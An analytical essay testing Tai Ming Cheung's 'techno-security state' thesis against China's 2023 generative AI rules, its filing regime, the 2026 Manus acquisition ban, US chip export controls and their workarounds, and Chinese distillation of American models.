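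*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), describes a similar division of labour. Beijing keeps state-owned enterprises in upstream and security-sensitive industries and leaves fast-moving fields such as AI to private firms. It steers those firms through incentives, official designations, party organisations inside companies and small state shareholdings known as "golden shares". Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, and the state now relies more on mandates that push the cost onto firms and banks. Cheung's picture of a state pouring in resources therefore needs some adjustment.

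DiPippo and colleagues also warn that centralisation risks suppressing the local experimentation behind China's earlier gains, though they don't claim to have measured this effect. DeepSeek succeeded during Xi's centralisation, which is some evidence that it has not yet done much harm in AI. Beijing has reasons to rein in the provinces. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres without much regard for demand or the power supply, and the new plan gives the centre more say over where they go. But the local freedom that allows unnecessary data centres also allows cities to back unusual start-ups.

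### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

If China's leaders fit Cheung's definition and maximise security, their rules for AI companies should reflect that. The best test is a set of rules they revised in public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT appeared. The CAC and six other central regulators issued the final version on 10 July (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft (*Translation*, 2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

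| Subject | April draft | July final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public only; research and internal use exempt |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
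| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve them |
| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal and correction, with a report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Real names required | A service agreement with registered users |
| Overuse | Measures to protect all users from addiction | Measures to protect minors |
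| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fine; suspension of service still possible |

Several duties in the draft were nearly impossible to meet, because no developer could guarantee that a language model's output was true or that a vast body of internet text was accurate and objective. The July text instead required developers to make an effort towards these goals. It also promised support, such as better access to public data and more efficient sharing of computing power, and committed regulators to a "tolerant and cautious" approach.

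The political requirements hardly changed. Providers must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and are still responsible for the content as its producers. Some provisions became stricter. The final rules name national security as one of their purposes and add harm to the nation's image to the list of forbidden content. Providers must report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the authorities. A new clause also lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they do not comply.

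### Filing and assessment

A company that offers the public its own model must assess the model's security and file it with the CAC through the regulator's local office if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An app that only calls a model already on file registers with the local office instead, which is a simpler procedure. Both kinds of service must show users which model they run on and its official number.

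The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 1,245 completed filings and 955 registrations by the end of October in its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October. The system evidently lets many services through, although the notice gives no figure for refusals or for companies that gave up.

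The national standard, in force since November 2025, supports the filing system and sets out what an assessment involves. A provider first samples each proposed source of training data, such as a website. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and filters everything before training. The people who label data must pass a test, and nobody may both label and review data within the same task. Finally, at least 90% of the model's sampled raw answers, before any further filter, must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all the others, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses every question.

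CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. The test's listed drafters include companies subject to it (Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The binding rules do much less to address the danger that an advanced model might escape human control. The 2023 measures have no clause on it, and they exempt research, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under them. The standard requires regular checks for hidden backdoors and software vulnerabilities, but 29 of its 31 risk types concern illegal and unhealthy information. Chinese standards officials discuss loss of control in their AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, but it is not binding. A regime that maximised security in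 every sense would presumably have addressed this danger in law.

Regulators have moved faster on chatbots that imitate people. The law firm Bird & Bird's bulletin *China TMT* reported in late 2025 that the CAC was planning measures on such services, and the November 2026 notice includes one such service among the new filings.

### Why the rules softened

One explanation is that the rules exist mainly to protect the party's control over public opinion. This fits Xi's security doctrine, which ranks internal political dangers first. Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication, also find that the measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. If the explanation is right, the drafters would relax almost any other requirement before those on political content, which is what they did. They also kept the security assessment for the services most able to sway public opinion.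 But this doesn't explain why they relaxed the other requirements at all.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees Chinese regulation as a balance between growth and control that shifts with the economy. She told DigiChina that officials often tolerate a new technology until its problems become obvious and then intervene forcefully, and that they have treated generative AI as permissively as the early internet. Her account predicts looser rules when growth is weak, which fits well with the timing in mid-2023, when China's recovery from the pandemic was disappointing and technology companies had just been through a long crackdown. It explains the April draft less well, because the CAC wrote strict rules for a young industry before it had caused much visible trouble in China.

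Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explains Chinese AI rules as the outcome of bargaining among agencies, scholars and companies. If so, the concessions should match the interests of those who had a say, and they mostly do. Universities and companies got their research exemption. The ministries for science, industry and economic planning signed a text with new clauses on chips, computing power and data, and the police ministry signed one with new duties to report users. Bargaining accounts for the details better than the other explanations do, but it is also the easiest to fit to any result after the fact, and the two texts do not record who asked for which change.

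The explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. Agencies may have bargained over the clauses while a weak economy strengthened the case for leniency and the party kept political content out of the negotiations.

The 2023 changes are harder to reconcile with "security-maximising" in its plain sense. Leaders who wanted as much security as possible would have kept assessments for every provider. Cheung could reply that a techno-security state needs strong AI companies, so relaxing the rules for them serves security in the long run. That is reasonable, but strict and lenient rules would then both count as evidence for his definition. The revision suggests a more modest reading, that the party insists on a minimum of political security and weighs anything beyond it against growth.

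### The Manus decision

A case from 2026 supports Cheung's argument better. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget. Engineers at a Beijing company developed its early version, and in mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. That December it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal the press valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

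China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, describe the announcement as a one-line statement that gave no reasons. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) adds only that the office for reviewing foreign investment had acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

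Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* explains that Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly". This wording probably allowed officials to treat an American purchase of a Singaporean company as an investment in a Chinese project. The review office prohibits a deal when it finds an effect on national security, so the procedure implies that it found one here, but nobody has said publicly which technology or data caused the concern. In January the Commerce Ministry had promised to check the deal against the rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment, but it announced no violation.

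Control of public opinion is a poor explanation here, since Meta had said that Manus would stop operating in China. Concern for growth could have been a reason either to block the sale or to allow it. The ban keeps a promising team out of an American company, but it gives Chinese founders and their investors reason to doubt that they will be able to sell. Beijing also reportedly stopped two of the co-founders from leaving the country. Dylan Loh, a political scientist quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), saw the decision as a sign that Beijing was ready to "securitise the AI space". Cheung's framework would lead one to expect such a decision, with the state accepting a commercial loss to keep strategic technology out of a rival's hands.

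Beijing may have had other motives, such as gaining leverage in negotiations, since it blocked the deal less than a month before Donald Trump was due to visit. But it did not later reverse the decision. In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that Manus was returning to independent operation. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the block as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules dating from 2021, so there are no earlier cases to show whether Beijing was applying a settled policy or making an example of one company.

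## Export controls and the AI competition with the United States

Cheung considers the American techno-security state stronger than the Chinese one. In *Innovate to Dominate*, he puts its cost at about 6% of GDP, against 3.5% for China's, according to The China Project. Based on 2021 GDP, those shares come to roughly $1.4 trillion and $0.6 trillion a year. These amounts are only a rough guide to strength, because China publishes little about its security spending and pays its engineers and soldiers less. In a March 2023 talk for a US military speaker series, Cheung still judged that the United States had the overall strategic advantage, and argued that top-down government holds back innovation in China's private firms.

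Cheung was less confident by late 2025. In his report from that year, he finds China starting to catch up in nuclear fusion, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing, though he does not list AI. He warns that the second Trump administration's cuts to federal research and disruption of leading universities could let China draw level "sooner rather than later". His figure of a 22% fall in federal science funding for 2026 comes from a budget proposal, which Congress can change. The warning also applies less directly to AI than to physics or biology, because private companies pay for most American AI development. The cuts would affect those companies later, through a shortage of trained researchers.

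Cheung proposes a dedicated science and technology department whose head has cabinet rank. He complains that too many departments compete over the subject and that the White House office responsible for it is small and low-ranking. His model is Vannevar Bush, who organised American research in the Second World War.

The handling of chip exports in November 2026 supports his complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a major new rule, but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A week earlier, the treasury secretary had accused Commerce of acting too late against a company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). However, Treasury and Commerce already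 have cabinet secretaries, so another cabinet post might only add another party to the dispute.

### Cheung's case against broad controls

Cheung bases his objection to broad export controls on his finding that military-civil fusion is modest. If few civilian firms work for the army, a rule that treats every Chinese buyer as a possible military supplier mostly affects companies that pose little danger.

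Cheung also doubts the narrower tool of listing Chinese organisations to which American firms may not sell without a licence. The China Project quotes him calling this "a useful but reactive and limited defense", because the organisations hide their identities and find new routes to foreign technology. He thinks American pressure also gives China more reason to do without American technology and has made the country harder to monitor, since Beijing began concealing its military-civil fusion work in 2019. He concludes that controls should be targeted.

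This argument contains a tension, because the most obvious targeted measure, a list of named buyers, is the one Cheung says China evades. Controls can instead target products. An early CSET policy brief on the Chinese army's chip orders described serious limitations in both a crackdown on military suppliers and a full embargo, and proposed controls based on high-end chips. Such controls cover a narrow range of products but affect every Chinese customer for them, including civilian ones. Cheung's book came out before the United States adopted this approach in October 2022, so his criticism was not aimed at it.

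The best answer to Cheung does not depend on military-civil fusion. The same advanced AI chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets. CSET analysts argued in April 2026 that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models, that DeepSeek and others trained many of these models on American-designed chips, and that the army is now adopting the models. Slowing the laboratories should therefore slow the army, even if no laboratory signs a defence contract.

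The argument that controls on Chinese laboratories also hold back the army is strong, but it has one weak point. The army can download the weights of American models as well as those of many Chinese ones, so the controls hold it back only to the extent that Chinese models are better than the free foreign alternatives. They currently are, so the argument holds.

The PLA also seeks the chips themselves. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The request counts against the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. No export regime is likely to reliably stop sixteen chips, but a company training a frontier model needs thousands or tens of thousands. If controls hurt the Chinese military, they probably do so mostly by limiting the companies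 that train these models.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements that covered the A100 and H100, Nvidia's best AI chips at the time (Burgiss 2025, *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*). Officials cited military-civil fusion as one reason. Earlier rules had tried to stop sales to military users, but if Beijing was removing the distinction between civilian and military buyers, sellers could no longer be sure which buyers were military. BIS therefore restricted chips by their performance, regardless of who in China was buying them. Cheung would say that this reasoning overstated fusion, but the performance rule makes sense even without fusion, for the reason CSET gives.

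Nvidia designed cut-down versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia followed with the weaker H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. In May, after industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

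The Trump administration then began to bargain. It blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 but soon allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue (Caixin, *Year in Review*, 2026). Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In December the administration agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25% of the revenue (Wang and Delach, *Acceleration or Autonomy*). A BIS rule in January 2026 capped the volume at half of sales to American customers, which IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated at about 890,000 chips.

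Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing's objections had kept Chinese companies from buying any as of mid-May, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. In July the head of BIS told Congress there had been "very few shipments", as FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026) reports.

Sales then picked up for a while. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said it was no longer shipping these chips to China but did not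 explain why.

The new BIS rule took effect two days later. It deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than the computing power of roughly 750 H200s. That amount would allow a Chinese firm to run a modest service but not to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

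Beijing's handling of the H200 complicates Cheung's point about self-reliance. If American pressure were the main reason China was trying to make its own chips, an American offer of better ones should have weakened that effort. Instead, Beijing limited imports while Chinese companies were short of computing power. Trivium China (2026) called this "a huge mistake" that protected chipmakers but hurt AI companies, which were already earning about a hundredth of their American rivals' revenue. Cheung could answer that years of controls had taught Chinese leaders not to rely on American supplies, even if Washington later offered them. That seems plausible, but it implies that relaxing the controls now would do little to slow China's drive for self-reliance.

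### Did the controls bite?

*Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds* (Jamestown Foundation, April 2026) gives one of the more favourable assessments of the controls. In it, Sunny Cheung (not Tai Ming Cheung) and Kai-shing Lau conclude from procurement records that the controls imposed "meaningful constraints until January 2026". The records also show buyers trying to get round them. According to the website Live in the Future, Jilin University and three other universities asked in late 2025 for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. No Chinese chip in production had that much, but the H200 did.

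The tenders suggest that the controls were restricting purchases, since a university that could buy H200s freely would not need to disguise the order. They also support Tai Ming Cheung's claim that pressure leads to concealment. However, the universities may have used the word "domestic" to satisfy Beijing's preference for Chinese products as much as to avoid American attention. The January date also needs careful interpretation, because Washington eased its licensing policy that month, but legal H200s did not reach China until some months later, and by then Beijing was the main obstacle.

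Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, judges the controls less favourably. He examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found 374 companies involved in the trade, some of them shell firms. He concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the army from getting American chips. The records don't quite prove this. Army units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, but, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out, the tenders do not show whether controlled chips ever arrived.

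C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found better evidence of purchases, though in small numbers. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The group considers its count far too low because it includes only chips named in the records.

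The large hardware imports are in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the dispute between Treasury and Commerce, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. It provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in the region, and American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether it diverted chips. Even if it diverted none, Chinese companies could still have rented the chips, because the controls did not prevent this until November 2026.

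Tai Ming Cheung was right that a determined buyer can get around export controls, at least for small orders. This is harder for a laboratory that wants its own large cluster. It can rent computing power abroad, buy chips at smugglers' prices or use Chinese chips, but each option means higher spending or lower performance.

### How much China still depends on others

Cheung's evidence of Chinese progress includes a drop in the number of chokepoint technologies, those for which China depends on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper close to the science ministry, named 35 of them, including semiconductors, the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, and operating systems. Cheung reports that the number had fallen to 14 by 2023.

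The second figure comes from a review by Chinese media organisations, which Cheung cites through an article credited to Xinhua, the state news agency. State media have a reason to report success, and a journalist may count a technology as mastered once one Chinese firm has made it, even if nobody can make it cheaply or in quantity. The count also gives high-strength stainless steel the same weight as lithography, which matters far more for AI. In the same report, Cheung gives a less optimistic assessment from a study for the Chinese Academy of Engineering, in which integrated circuits were among the five industrial sectors where China was furthest behind. A later update projected that all five would still lag in 2030.

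DeepSeek has had similar problems, though with some recent progress. According to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of a commission that advises the US Congress, Chinese authorities reportedly pushed the company to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's chips, and it ran into unstable performance and slow connections between the chips. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, reportedly works closely with chips from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon.

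### Is distillation a case of IDAR?

In IDAR (introduce, digest, assimilate and re-innovate), an organisation first acquires a foreign technology, legally or otherwise. Its engineers work out how the technology functions, learn to make it, and then change the design until they have their own product. China's high-speed trains, which were developed from Japanese and European designs, are a standard example.

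Distillation looks like a new version of the same thing. A laboratory sends many prompts to a stronger model, such as Claude, and trains its own model on the answers. This brings in foreign capability, which the laboratory may then improve with its own methods.

Distillation fits the middle steps of IDAR less well. An engineer who takes a train apart learns how it was built, but a laboratory that distils a model learns only how the model answers, without getting its weights, its training data or the methods behind it. The laboratory can copy a skill without understanding how the model acquired it, and may have to start again when a better American model appears. Distillation therefore risks prolonging the dependence that IDAR is supposed to end.

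The state's role also differs. The USCC staff observe that Chinese leaders have pressed companies to use domestic chips but have not put similar pressure on them over training methods. Beijing seems to tolerate distillation more than direct it. Cheung has not applied IDAR to language models, and the comparison is loose.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. Distillation is indeed common and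 not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models, and the USCC staff describe Chinese firms using fraudulent accounts for distillation.

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the case for chip controls is somewhat weaker, because China gained most from a method that those controls do not block. But a laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers it collects and to serve its customers.

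### How anti-statist is the United States?

Recent federal policy fits poorly with Cheung's description of the American system as "anti-statist." In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had already awarded. Its share of Nvidia's China revenue is an even greater departure, because the government earns money from exports it had restricted as a danger to national security. For the H200, it collects the money as a 25% tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. Selling permission to export fits neither the rewards Cheung associates with American agencies nor the orders and penalties he associates with Chinese ones.

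In the Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, divides U.S. policy into three stages. The first Trump administration restricted particular firms, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China develops frontier AI, from chip design to memory. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. Cai finds that it leaves more to the president's discretion and makes more deals. In Cai's view, all three administrations regarded China as the main strategic competitor in AI.

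Private money still dominates American AI. Cai cites Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, which put private AI investment in the United States at about 23 times China's in 2025, excluding Chinese state funds. American companies also choose which models to build, and they can change government policy. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. "Anti-statist" therefore still fairly describes how Americans develop AI, but not how they trade in AI chips, because officials now decide who may buy them, how many, and what the sale costs the seller.

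### Whether each side confirms the other's fears

The 15th Five-Year Plan no longer describes the era as one of "peace and development", as the USCC staff point out, and it calls for a stronger fight against sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for American rules that apply outside the United States. It also seeks to speed up the transfer of civilian technology to the army. American officials can cite that goal to justify more export controls, which Chinese officials can then cite to justify the goal. In April 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that military AI was emerging as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

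Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the result as a paradox in which each act of coercion gives the other side more reason to reduce its dependence, so the same threat works less well the next time. Her main examples are American chips and Chinese rare earths. Cai is more cautious about whether this applies to China. Pressure raises costs first and may lead to substitution later, but it could entrench the gap if companies respond by duplicating one another's work or settling for inferior substitutes.

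The October 2022 controls probably strengthened a fear that Chinese leaders already held, and Nvidia's unexplained halt in November 2026 will not have changed their minds. Beijing launched Made in China 2025, its plan for self-reliance in advanced manufacturing, seven years before the controls, and Cheung dates the revival of the techno-security state to the Belgrade bombing of 1999. American worries about the Chinese army's use of civilian technology also predate DeepSeek.
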